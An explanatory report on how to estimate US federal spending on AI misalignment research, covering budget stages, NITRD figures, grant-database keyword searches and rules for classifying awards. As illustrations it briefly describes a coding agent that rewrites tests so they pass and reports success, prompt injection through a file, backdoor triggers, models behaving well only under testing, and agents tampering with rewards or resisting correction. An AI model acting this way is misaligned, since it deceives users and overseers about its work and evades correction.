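# Estimating US federal spending on AI misalignment research

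## What is being counted

US federal spending on AI misalignment research is the money that federal agencies spend in a given year on research into keeping AI systems from pursuing aims that their developers or users did not intend. No agency publishes a figure for it. Estimating it requires grant records, programme budgets and a fair amount of judgement, and the result depends heavily on what the estimator counts.

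### Misalignment and its neighbours

Suppose a company tells an AI coding agent to repair a program until all of its automated tests pass. When the agent cannot find the fault, it rewrites the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does, then reports the job finished. The agent pursued passing tests instead of the working program the company wanted, even though nobody attacked it, it was capable of editing code, and the person who gave the instruction wanted nothing harmful.

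Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment research is research whose stated purpose is to prevent, detect or correct misalignment. The definition relies on stated purpose because someone reading a grant record can check what purpose the applicant wrote down, but little else.

The same agent could go wrong in ways that have little to do with its aims. It might repair modern code well but fail on a bank's forty-year-old program written in an obscure dialect. That is a failure of robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs. If a criminal asked the agent for ransomware and got it, that would be misuse, because the harmful aim comes from the user. A thief copying the model off the company's servers would be a security breach, however well the model behaved.

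Some research fits more than one category. For example, an attacker can make an AI agent act against its user by hiding an instruction in a file the agent reads. This is a robustness failure, because the file is a hostile input, and also a security vulnerability. A researcher who studies why the model followed the attacker's instruction over the user's may well describe the work as alignment. An estimate needs a rule for such cases, and different rules produce very different totals.

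Interpretability and AI control are also closely related to misalignment research. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, including its internal workings. It might help researchers detect a wrong aim before it has any effect, but it can equally help a hospital understand why a model flagged a scan. AI control is the use of safeguards such as monitoring, restricted permissions and human review to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

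Federal documents more often use the broader term "trustworthy AI", which covers safety, robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy and security. This breadth makes spending on misalignment hard to count. For example, the fiscal 2025 budget request proposed a $28.8 million rise in the Energy Department's AI spending. NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research, attributes the rise to a list of items that includes core research for trustworthy AI, privacy-preserving technologies and graduate fellowships. The list doesn't show how much of the money, if any, would have gone to misalignment.

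The same request included $30 million more for the department's nuclear security agency to start building computing infrastructure for adversarial testing of AI systems. The testing topics included critical infrastructure, insider threats and export controls. Someone adding up AI safety spending would probably count this money, but most of it seems to address misuse rather than misalignment.

### How the money moves

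The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to the end of September 2025. Federal money goes through three stages that are easy to confuse. *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, describes an appropriation as a provision of law that gives an agency budget authority, or permission to enter into agreements that commit the Treasury to pay. When the agency signs such an agreement, it makes an obligation, which legally commits the money even if no one has received it yet. The payment itself is an outlay.

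These stages can fall years apart, so the year a grant belongs to can depend on which stage is counted. The average research grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal 2025 was worth an estimated $192,400 a year and ran for three years, or about $577,000 in all, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). If NSF commits the whole sum at the start, the obligation falls in one year and the university draws the cash over three. NSF also has two years to commit its research money, so a fiscal 2025 appropriation can become a fiscal 2026 obligation.

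The President's budget request comes before any of this and is only a proposal. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, more than twice as much. Several of the most quotable federal AI figures are requests, so they are not reliable forecasts of funding.

Congress typically funds research and development through nine of its twelve regular appropriations bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of the fiscal 2026 budget. No single law therefore covers all the spending. The Service puts federal research and development funding across all fields at about $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025.

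Agencies fund research through several legal forms. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, with little agency involvement. A cooperative agreement does the same, but the agency is closely involved. Under a contract, the government buys something for its own use, such as a study or software. Defence agencies also use "other transactions", which are flexible agreements exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. NSF also gives fellowships, equipment grants and conference grants. "Award" here means any one grant, contract or agreement as it appears in a federal database.

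Some research involves no award because government employees do it in government laboratories. The most important example for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows $843.9 million enacted for its laboratory programmes in fiscal 2026 and $729.2 million requested for fiscal 2027. Those sums cover everything from measurement services to AI. The salary of a NIST scientist who spends the year testing models for deceptive behaviour comes from that account and does not appear in grant records.

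### What the government does publish

The best official source on AI research spending is NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. It sorts federal computing research into twelve subject categories, including AI, but has no category for misalignment or AI safety.

Agencies report AI spending to NITRD in two parts. Core AI research goes in the AI category. Work that includes AI but mainly concerns another subject, such as robotics or the analysis of large datasets, goes in one of the other eleven categories, and NITRD totals the AI-related portion of it separately. For fiscal 2025, the estimate is $2,357.4 million for core research and $1,833.9 million for AI-related work in the other categories. The total, about $4.19 billion, is roughly 2% of all federal research and development spending.

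Combining the two parts for each agency gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Department of Energy | 467.5 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| Department of War, without DARPA | 483.3 | 530.6 | 394.3 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
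| NIST | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| All others | 491.0 | 480.6 | 336.8 |
| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

(The Department of War is the former Department of Defense, and DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is its arm for high-risk research.)

The health institutes are the largest funder on this list, with $1.26 billion in 2025. More than three quarters of that is cross-cutting money, and $533 million of it is in the category for managing and analysing large datasets. Very little of that is likely to concern an AI system's aims. The last column shows what the White House requested before fiscal 2026 began, and NITRD warns that the figures do not necessarily match final spending. Given what Congress then did for NSF, the apparent drop of a third reflects the administration's priorities and is a poor guide to the money researchers received.

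Another figure in circulation is $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. It comes from the older fiscal 2025 request of $3,316.1 million, which is part of a series that NITRD's website wrongly describes as "nondefense" investment. The agency-by-agency breakdown of that request includes about $676 million for DARPA, the Army, the Navy and other defence bodies, and without them the total is about $2.64 billion. The newer estimate for fiscal 2025, based on the appropriations Congress enacted, is $3.34 billion without DARPA and the rest of the Department of War. So $3.3 billion is a decent figure for non-defence AI research that year, but only by coincidence. The $2.64 billion and $3.34 billion totals both still include the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which looks after the weapons stockpile.

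NSF's own figures also agree only loosely. Its web page on AI puts its investments at "over $700 million each year". The page is now titled NSF's *Super Intelligence* because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt that term, which will complicate keyword searches of federal records. NSF's budget documents are more exact. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2026 request, lists $635.65 million for AI in the fiscal 2024 plan, including $342.18 million for CISE, the directorate for computer and information science and engineering. The fiscal 2025 plan has $965.18 million, and the fiscal 2027 request has $655.23 million.

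NITRD's figure for NSF's AI funding is $189 million higher than NSF's own for fiscal 2024 and $75 million lower for fiscal 2025. NSF says in a footnote that its figures may overlap with other topics and programmes, and the two sources define "AI research" differently. Because official counts of one agency's AI funding can differ by that much in a single year, nobody should expect a precise estimate for a small subfield.

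Some federal descriptions of AI research come close to mentioning misalignment. NITRD divides its AI category into six focus areas, without giving a dollar amount for any of them. The area on security and resilience includes strengthening the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, but also countering AI-driven cyber threats and protecting models from tampering. NSF's plans for fiscal 2026 mentioned the "explainability and robustness" of AI-based decisions. The plans for fiscal 2027 changed this to "interpretability, control and robustness", which is closer to the vocabulary of misalignment research, but they also give no figure. A note in the older NITRD tables comes closest to describing the problem itself. It lists the ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as an example of core AI research, and classifies it under cybersecurity.

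### The estimate as a formula

Since no budget line exists, an estimator has to go award by award. The total for a given fiscal year is

T = Σ (a × w × s)

where T is federal spending on misalignment research and the sign Σ means "work out the product for every award and add up the results".

The first symbol, a, is the award's dollar amount for that year. For a multi-year award, this is usually its annualised value, the total divided by the number of years.

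The second, w, is the fraction of the award that counts as misalignment research. It runs from 0 for a project on crop images to 1 for a project entirely about misalignment. Some estimators allow only 0 and 1, and others allow fractions in between.

The third, s, is the fraction of the money that is federal. It is 1 for most awards and less than 1 for co-funded ones, where a company or foundation has put its own money into a federal programme.

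If an average NSF research grant of $192,400 a year funds a project that is half about misalignment and half about ordinary robustness, and a private foundation supplies a fifth of the money, then a is $192,400, w is 0.5 and s is 0.8, and the grant adds $76,960 to T. NSF expected to make about 5,800 research grants in fiscal 2025, so the sum has thousands of terms, nearly all of them zero. In-house work has no award record, so the estimator has to enter each laboratory programme as if it were an award and guess the value of a.

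Errors in w distort the estimate most. A database will supply a reasonable value for a, and s is rarely far from 1, but w depends on the judgement of a person reading an abstract. A shortcut is to apply one overall percentage to NITRD's total instead of assessing each award. One per cent of $4.19 billion is about $42 million, and a tenth of one per cent is about $4 million. The official figures give no reason to prefer either percentage. The $4.19 billion is also not a strict ceiling, because NITRD lists IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, as a participant but has no row for it in the tables.

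## Searching grant databases by keyword

NSF alone makes thousands of grants a year, and very few of them concern misalignment, so estimators who add up spending award by award usually search a database for likely words and read the results. Their total omits any relevant award that the search misses.

### The databases

Most searches use one or more of these four sources:

| Database | Coverage | Text to search | Main gaps |
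|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Award Search | NSF | Title and abstract | All other agencies |
| NIH RePORTER | National Institutes of Health (NIH) and some other health agencies | Title, abstract and index terms | Nearly all AI research outside health |
| USAspending | Grants and contracts across the government | A description that the agency enters | Classified and in-house work |
| Dimensions (commercial) | Grants from dozens of US agencies | Title, abstract if there is one, and an assigned field of research | Most contracts, and anything agencies don't publish |

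The third column matters because agencies differ in how much detail they enter. For NSF awards, the USAspending description reproduces the abstract, but other agencies often enter only a line or two. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) gives the example of crime-prevention grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Local housing officials used the money to buy cameras, and some used facial recognition, but neither the cameras nor the facial recognition appears in the spending records.

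Bateyko and Levy also measured how many relevant documents a keyword search misses when it covers only short summaries. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity (documents inviting applications) that non-defence agencies issued between 2009 and 2024. They searched the full text for 13 AI terms, read the 633 notices that matched, and kept the 407 that concerned AI. Then they searched for the same terms in the short summaries of those 407 notices on Grants.gov, the government's site for grant announcements. Only 68 of the summaries (17%) matched.

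Searching spending records worked better, though still not well. The 2024 notices corresponded to 55 programme listings on USAspending, and an AI term appeared in the records of only 36. Some of the other 19 may have funded no AI work, since a notice can invite AI projects without attracting any. These searches were for AI in general, and a one-line description is even less likely to mention misalignment, which is a much narrower subject.

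Dimensions, a database owned by Digital Science, gathers grant records from many agencies in one place. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used it to compile 235,692 competitive grants from 45 federal agencies, with start dates from January 2017 to May 2023. NIH made about 89,000 of the grants and NSF about 67,000, together two thirds of the total. The Agriculture Department's research institute came third with just over 15,000, and no other agency reached 10,000.

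That imbalance is partly real, because NIH and NSF exist largely to give grants, and partly a result of how agencies report. The raw data contained 64 funder names. NSF's grants were listed under seven separate directorates, and the Energy Department's under eight offices and the department's own name, so anyone adding up money by funder has to merge these names first. Some records named only the "Department of Defense", which makes no competitive grants itself, and Schoeberl and Dohmen could not tell which military agency had paid. The intelligence agencies' IARPA does not appear at all.

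NIST's entry also looks odd because more than 90% of its grants in the set went to companies, although NIST funds a good deal of university research. Dimensions probably includes NIST's small-business awards but omits much of the rest. This is a serious gap for an estimate of misalignment spending, since NIST houses CAISI.

Schoeberl and Dohmen found 19,459 AI grants, about 3,200 a year. They identified them using a field that Dimensions assigns automatically, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". Before relying on it, they read 200 random records from the whole set and found the assigned data mostly accurate. They did not divide the AI grants by topic, so the grants are useful mainly as a pool to search within. Bateyko and Levy point out that commercial database companies can clean and link federal data but cannot supply what an agency left out.

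### Running a search

The first step is to choose search terms. Bateyko and Levy took theirs from official definitions of AI, which makes the list easy to defend. Another method is to start with a few clearly relevant awards, note the words their abstracts use, and add synonyms and alternative spellings. For misalignment, the list might include "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the intended task), "scalable oversight" (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) and "deceptive behaviour". A list drawn only from familiar awards will tend to find similar ones.

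Next, the estimator searches titles and abstracts for the terms and saves the results with the date and the exact query. Agencies amend their records, so the same search may return different results six months later.

Records with the same title and abstract can be separate awards, because when several universities share a project, NSF often gives each one its own award with its own money. The estimator should count every award, but can read the abstract once and apply the judgement to all of them. True duplicates appear when the same award comes from two databases. Matching award numbers usually finds them, because USAspending lists NSF grants under NSF's own numbers. USAspending also stores each change to an award as a separate transaction, and NIH RePORTER has a new record for each year of a project's funding, so counting rows in either one would count some awards several times.

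The last step is to read the results, or a random sample of them, against a written rule for what qualifies. It helps to have two people read the same awards separately, since their disagreements show where the rule is vague.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search worked. Precision is the share of the awards it found that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant awards that it found.

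Here is an invented example. A database holds 10,000 awards, of which 100 are misalignment research, and a keyword search returns 150.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not found | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a keyword search returns 150 awards, of which 60 are relevant, and misses another 40 relevant awards. Its precision is 60 / 150, or 40%, and its recall is 60 / 100, or 60%. If every award is worth $200,000 a year, the true total is $20 million. An estimator who counts all 150 results gets $30 million. One who reads them and discards the irrelevant ones gets $12 million, which is $8 million too low because it leaves out the 40 awards the search missed.

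Bateyko and Levy's full-text search had a precision of 64%, since 407 of its 633 results were relevant. If those 407 notices are treated as everything relevant, searching only the summaries for the same terms would have had a recall of 17%, with the whole loss due to the shorter text.

An estimator can correct low precision by reading the results, but low recall is harder to detect and correct. In the invented example, the 40 missed awards are scattered among 9,850 others, about one in 250. Suppose the estimator reads a random 200 of the rejected awards to check for missed ones. The sample has about a 44% chance of containing no relevant awards, in which case the estimator could easily conclude that the search was complete.

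### Estimating what two searches missed

A better way to check recall is to run a second search with different words and see how much the results overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They tag some fish, put them back, then see what share of the next catch has tags.

Let n1 be the number of relevant awards that keyword list A finds, n2 the number that list B finds, and m the number that both find. N is the unknown number of relevant awards in the database. If the lists are independent, meaning that an award's chance of turning up in one doesn't depend on whether it turns up in the other, then list A should find the same share of list B's awards as it finds of all relevant awards:

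m / n2 = n1 / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

In the invented example, list A has 60 relevant awards, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is correct. Together the lists contain 80 different awards, so about 20 are on neither.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the two lists are independent. Two people who know the same field will write similar lists, and both lists will be better at finding abstracts that use the field's usual phrases. Suppose list B still finds 50 relevant awards, but list A also finds 45 of them. The estimated total is now 60 × 50 / 45, or about 67. The lists together found 65 awards, so the search looks nearly complete, with about two awards missed, when it actually missed 35.

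The estimate can also be too high. If list A uses machine learning terms and list B uses control engineering terms, each may find a separate research community. An overlap of only 15 awards would then give an estimate of 200, twice the true number. Irrelevant results left in the data also raise the estimate, because the two lists tend to return different false positives.

It is therefore better if one of the two lists doesn't come from keywords. An estimator could collect federal award numbers from the acknowledgements of published misalignment papers, then check how many of those awards the keyword search found. That list has its own bias towards older and more productive projects, but it doesn't depend on the wording of award abstracts. Neither method helps much with an award that has an uninformative description and has produced no papers.

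### False positives and false negatives

"Alignment" is the most obvious search term, but a poor one because other fields use the word too. In biology, sequence alignment means lining up stretches of DNA or protein to see where they match, and NIH funds a great deal of research that uses it. Teachers align lessons with standards, and engineers align antennas. A search for "align" with any ending would also return "Supporting Talent with Aligned Resources for STEM Students", an NSF-funded scholarship project for low-income students at four Montana colleges.

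Requiring a second term such as "machine learning" removes the scholarships but leaves many other false positives. Biologists use machine learning for sequence alignment, and AI researchers also say "alignment" when they train a model to match pictures with captions. DARPA's In the Moment programme is harder to classify. It studies how to match automated decision aids to the human decision-makers whom people trust, in settings such as battlefield medicine where experts disagree. Under a definition based on stated purpose, it is probably a false positive, because its main question is when people should hand over a difficult decision. A broader definition might include it because it involves alignment between an AI system and human judgement.

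Searching for "alignment" also misses relevant work. NSF's grant programme for safe AI, announced in 2023, is called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), and an applicant can propose to keep a learning system within its designers' intentions without writing "alignment". The search would also miss an abstract that instead uses NSF's recent phrase, "interpretability, control and robustness".

The best-documented case of a keyword search going wrong in federal grant records has nothing to do with AI. In October 2024 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF awards that, in their view, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or related political ideas. They had searched award descriptions from USAspending for 699 words and phrases and then narrowed the results:

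| Stage | Awards left |
|---|---|
| All NSF awards from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| At least one keyword | 29,099 |
| More than one keyword | 25,981 |
| A formula confirms the words form a DEI phrase | 12,295 |
| More than one such keyword or phrase | 6,580 |
| Removing awards where words like "barrier" and "black" had other meanings | 3,514 |
| After staff read 1,461 awards individually | 3,483 |

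The opening search matched 90% of everything NSF funded. Most of the later steps were mechanical, and many mistakes remained. After the committee released the full database in February 2025, ProPublica found a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, which seems to have been included because its abstract uses "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. In a project on biosensors, "POC" stood for "point of care", not "people of color". Undark (2025) reported on a researcher whose listed project was meant to help throat cancer patients recover from radiation therapy.

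Such examples prove that errors exist, but measuring how common they are requires reading a random sample. The blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reviewed 100 random abstracts from the database, judging that 40 fitted the committee's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. Precision was therefore between 40% and 60%, depending on how the borderline cases are counted, with a further margin of about ten percentage points either way because the sample was small. These are one reader's judgements on a politically charged question, though that reader thought most cases weren't close.

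The committee's staff had also read awards by hand, and removed only 31 of the 1,461 they checked, or 2%. Those awards weren't chosen at random, since they included every award over $1 million, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 40%. The readers almost certainly applied different rules. A hand check of awards on misalignment could go wrong in the same way if the reader counts every award that mentions safety as misalignment research.

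The blogger estimated that about 90% of the false positives came from a routine sentence near the end of the abstract promising outreach to women or minorities. The projects themselves were on subjects like battery-free devices or ovarian cancer. ProPublica found that more than two dozen listed awards contained the same description of the NSF programme that funded them, and NSF's wording may have triggered the keywords. Keyword searches of AI abstracts have the same problem. If a programme's standard description mentions "safe and trustworthy AI", a search for those words will match every award that repeats the description, including awards for work on crop images.

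Both ProPublica and the blogger looked only at awards on the list, so their checks say nothing about its recall.

The blogger read 100 abstracts in about an hour. At that speed, reading abstracts for the roughly 3,200 AI grants that Schoeberl and Dohmen counted in a typical year would take 32 hours. Judging whether a project concerns misalignment is harder and might take two or three times as long, but that is still only a few weeks' work for one person. An estimator with that much time should search with very broad terms, or take every AI award, and have a person sort the results, because narrow keywords save little time and exclude relevant awards before anyone reads them.

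### When the official words change

Keyword searches also make years hard to compare, because the results can suggest that funding fell when only the terminology changed. Suppose agencies fund 100 relevant awards every year. If a keyword list finds 60 of them one year but only 40 after applicants adopt new terms, the count drops by a third even though funding has not changed.

Federal language about AI has shifted away from "safety" since the start of 2025. President Biden's main order on AI, from 2023, was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development. President Trump rescinded it in early 2025, and that June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A researcher whose project was about AI safety in 2023 now has good reason to call it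 AI security or control.

"Security" is a much worse search term than "safety" because it also matches grants on ordinary cybersecurity, national security and food security. An estimator who keeps searching for "safety" will probably see a decline, while one who switches to "security" will probably see a sharp increase.

Applicants seem to adapt their wording to what they think a funder wants. The blogger thought researchers added the outreach sentences because they expected NSF to mark them down otherwise. Applicants can also have reason to avoid a word. Michigan Public (2025) reported in February that NSF was using parts of the Senate committee's keyword list. The list includes "biased" and "biases", which are common in research on how AI models go wrong, so some applicants have probably started avoiding them.

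A much more abrupt change came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and it uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) repeats that definition with "[Super]" where the law has "artificial". The technology is the same, so a search over several years needs both names.

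*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing grants are exempt from the order, so older award records should keep their wording. The wording of new records is harder to predict, partly because the order binds only the government and applicants write most of each abstract.

Early evidence is mixed. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Newsweek, 6 December 2026), Giella reported that agencies were mostly complying but that both terms still appeared on their websites. The Energy Department had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in the text, including one titled "AI-extended Interfacial Separations". In that announcement, the agency changed its own wording but kept some project names as they were.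 NSF has a link labelled "Find funding in SI" that runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

Adding "SI" to a keyword list creates new false positives. It is a common abbreviation for suicidal ideation in mental health research, and a search that ignores capital letters will also match "Si", the symbol for silicon. Searching for the full phrase avoids these matches but may still return grants unrelated to misalignment. "Superintelligence" used to be a rare and useful search term because people who wrote about AI far more capable than humans were often worried about controlling it, but an agency may now use "super intelligence" to describe software that predicts crop yields. The older sense usually appears as one word and the official term as two, so searching for the exact one-word spelling may still separate them if applicants follow that distinction.

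The best protection against changes in terminology is to search every year with the same combined list of old and new terms and report how many awards each term finds per year. If matches for "artificial intelligence" fall while matches for "super intelligence" rise by the same amount, funding probably hasn't changed. Recall can also be estimated separately before and after a change in terminology, for instance by reading every AI award from one month on either side of it. NSF's programme codes are another check because an award keeps its code however the applicant describes the work, though agencies also close and rename programmes.

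## Telling misalignment research from robustness research

After collecting a few thousand AI awards, an estimator still has to choose w, the the share of each award that counts in the formula. An award for work on crop images gets a weight of zero. Awards on robustness, interpretability or security are harder to weight, because the researchers study failures that resemble misalignment, or use the same techniques as misalignment research, but never mention misalignment. At least four rules for sorting these awards are defensible, and they produce different totals from the same records.

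### Four sorting rules

The simplest approach is to classify awards by stated aim, counting those whose applicants write that the work is meant to prevent, detect or correct misalignment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sorted NSF awards by stated aim, but used a single class for "robustness/safety". Anyone can check classifications by stated aim against the public record, but they depend too much on phrasing. Two teams running the same experiments can be classified differently because only one included a sentence about misalignment.

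Sorting by method means listing techniques and counting any award that uses one of them, whatever the researchers' motives. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means working out a system's goal from human behaviour or feedback. A list for misalignment would probably keep the last two and drop robustness. Techniques are fairly easy to spot in an abstract, but some relevant work doesn't use one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, raise this problem with treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude theoretical work on why a capable system might try to accumulate resources, and attempts to estimate how likely that is.

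An estimator can also classify awards by the failure the research guards against, counting those that address a system pursuing the wrong goal and excluding those that address unfamiliar inputs or attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm in settings without an adversary. But its definition covers uncertainty about both inputs and goals, so it doesn't separate misalignment research from research on robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

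The last option is to discount each award, multiplying it by a fraction based on how much the project is likely to help with misalignment, whatever the applicant wrote. A project on image classifiers might get 0.05 and one on deceptive language models 0.9.

### Six projects, four totals

Suppose six university teams each receive $200,000 a year.

- Adversarial images: the team alters pictures so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, then trains a classifier that is harder to fool.
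- Unfamiliar roads: a driving system learned in sunshine, and the team wants it to cope with snow.
- Reverse-engineering: the team takes a language model apart to find the internal computations behind its answers. The abstract promises a better scientific understanding of such models and nothing more.
- Human feedback: people compare pairs of a robot's actions, and the team infers from their choices what they want, so that the robot pursues the goal its users have in mind.
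- Formal verification: the team proves mathematically that a drone's controller can never steer it out of a permitted area.
- Hidden triggers: an attacker who tampers with training data can make a model behave normally until it meets a certain phrase, then do what the attacker wants. The team looks for ways to find such triggers, also called backdoors.

The method column below assumes a list made up of interpretability, learning from feedback and searching models for hidden behaviour. The discounts are invented.

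| Project | Stated aim | Method | Failure | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar roads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reverse-engineering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Formal verification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hidden triggers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$600,000** | **$400,000** | **$340,000** |

The three yes-or-no rules agree on four of the six. A car that brakes too late in snow has the right goal but lacks the ability to achieve it. Formal verification gets a zero because it proves that the controller meets its specification, and misalignment often starts with a specification that doesn't capture what people wanted.

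The reverse-engineering and hidden-trigger awards are hard to classify. If the reverse-engineering team had added that its work could help developers catch deceptive models, the award would count by stated aim, and that column's total would double without any change to the research. The hidden-trigger applicants wrote about attackers, so their stated aim is security, but the award counts by failure because a model with a trigger pursues an aim that its developers never intended. An estimator who follows *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would not count it by failure, because somebody planted the trigger on purpose. The techniques might also help find a model that has learned, with no attacker involved, to behave well only during tests.

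Even a human feedback project that passes the stated-aim rule would fail it if the same work were described as a way for robots to learn from fewer demonstrations.

### The case for a narrow count

People choose different rules because they disagree about what the estimate is for. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a blog post last updated in January 2025, counts only research on reducing risks from advanced AI. It leaves out subjects such as fairness and privacy on the grounds that work on advanced AI is more important and more neglected.

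The point about neglect has some force. Carmakers need vehicles that can handle snow, and banks need fraud detectors that criminals can't easily fool, so they would want robustness research even if nobody worried about misalignment. Adding it to the total would make misalignment research look well funded, when most of the money would have gone to the same laboratories anyway. A donor deciding where the next dollar would do the most good has good reason to leave it out.

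Asking whether work would have happened anyway helps a donor judge the effect of the money, but it doesn't show what the money bought. Applied consistently, this test would also exclude research directly on misalignment whenever a company would have paid for it. Learning from human feedback might be the first work excluded, because AI companies have an obvious commercial interest in models that follow instructions. This objection seems decisive for an estimate of spending, though a separate figure for neglected work could still be reported.

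The term "advanced AI" is also hard to apply to an abstract. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted conference papers into classes that separate safety research on "highly capable systems" from reliability research on "narrow or deployed models". By these definitions, reverse-engineering a leading language model is safety research, and reverse-engineering an image classifier is reliability research. This division is reasonable before the language model goes on sale, but afterward the model is both highly capable and deployed, so research on it fits both definitions.

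### The case for one field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a much wider view of AI safety. They searched two large indexes of research papers, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and cut the 2,783 results to 383, which they read in full. They sorted these papers into eight types by the risk addressed. The largest type was noise and outliers in data, and the smallest was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that tamper with their own reward signals or resist correction. They put most work on agents whose goals conflict with human preferences under a different type, lack of control enforcement.

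All six test projects have counterparts in their review, so an estimator who adopts their view of the field would count the full $1.2 million, six times the total from counting projects by stated aim. They argue that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, and that researchers with different worries share methods and vocabulary. Someone who studies how to keep a robot within limits while it explores may be concerned with factory robots or with much more capable systems, and the mathematics can be the same. Splitting that person's grant between "robustness" and "misalignment" would be fairly arbitrary.

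The relative sizes of their eight groups are weaker evidence than their examples, and should not be read as relative amounts of money. The search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to return a lot of robustness research. It ended on 1 November 2023 and, as they acknowledge, missed many preprints and all of the online forums where some alignment researchers publish.

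A more basic problem with using their argument to settle the count is that robustness research can be part of AI safety without being misalignment research. Similarly, breast cancer research is part of cancer research, but someone who asks how much the government spends on breast cancer research doesn't want the figure for all cancer research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose an even wider boundary, under which any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is AI safety research, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Their reasons are practical, since the way people define a field affects which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. These are good reasons to define AI safety broadly, but they have little bearing on how to count misalignment research, which is only one part of it.

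Broad definitions also differ on borderline topics. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks AI safety papers using a deliberately broad definition. It includes robustness, explainability, reward specification and alignment, but excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates because no objective definition exists.

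### The case for a discount

Counting adjacent work at a discount seems like a sensible compromise, since such work surely helps a little. The *Overview* post reports a similar argument that academia is huge and does a lot of research on subjects like transparency and robustness, so its contribution stays large even after a heavy discount.

The arithmetic is right, but it also makes discounts risky. A hypothetical portfolio might have 10 awards plainly about misalignment and 300 on adjacent subjects, each worth $200,000 a year. The core awards would total $2 million a year and the adjacent ones $60 million.

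| Weight on adjacent awards | Core | Adjacent after discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| 0.01 | $2 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 0.1 | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| 0.5 | $2 million | $30 million | $32 million |

At any weight above about 0.03, adjacent work makes up most of the total, and nobody can observe whether the right weight is 0.01 or 0.1. The *Overview* post had the same difficulty estimating academic funding. Its best guess was about $1 million a year, with bounds of $220,000 and $64 million depending on whose contributions it included.

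Experts may not be able to narrow such a range. In *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy*, three senior psychiatrists separately rated 428 federally funded schizophrenia projects on how likely each was to improve patients' lives within 20 years. They agreed well about which projects were "very unlikely" to help, but poorly about which were "likely" to. All three rated 302 of the 428 (71%) "very unlikely". Likewise, people estimating misalignment spending would probably all reject the crop images but disagree about the weights that determine the total.

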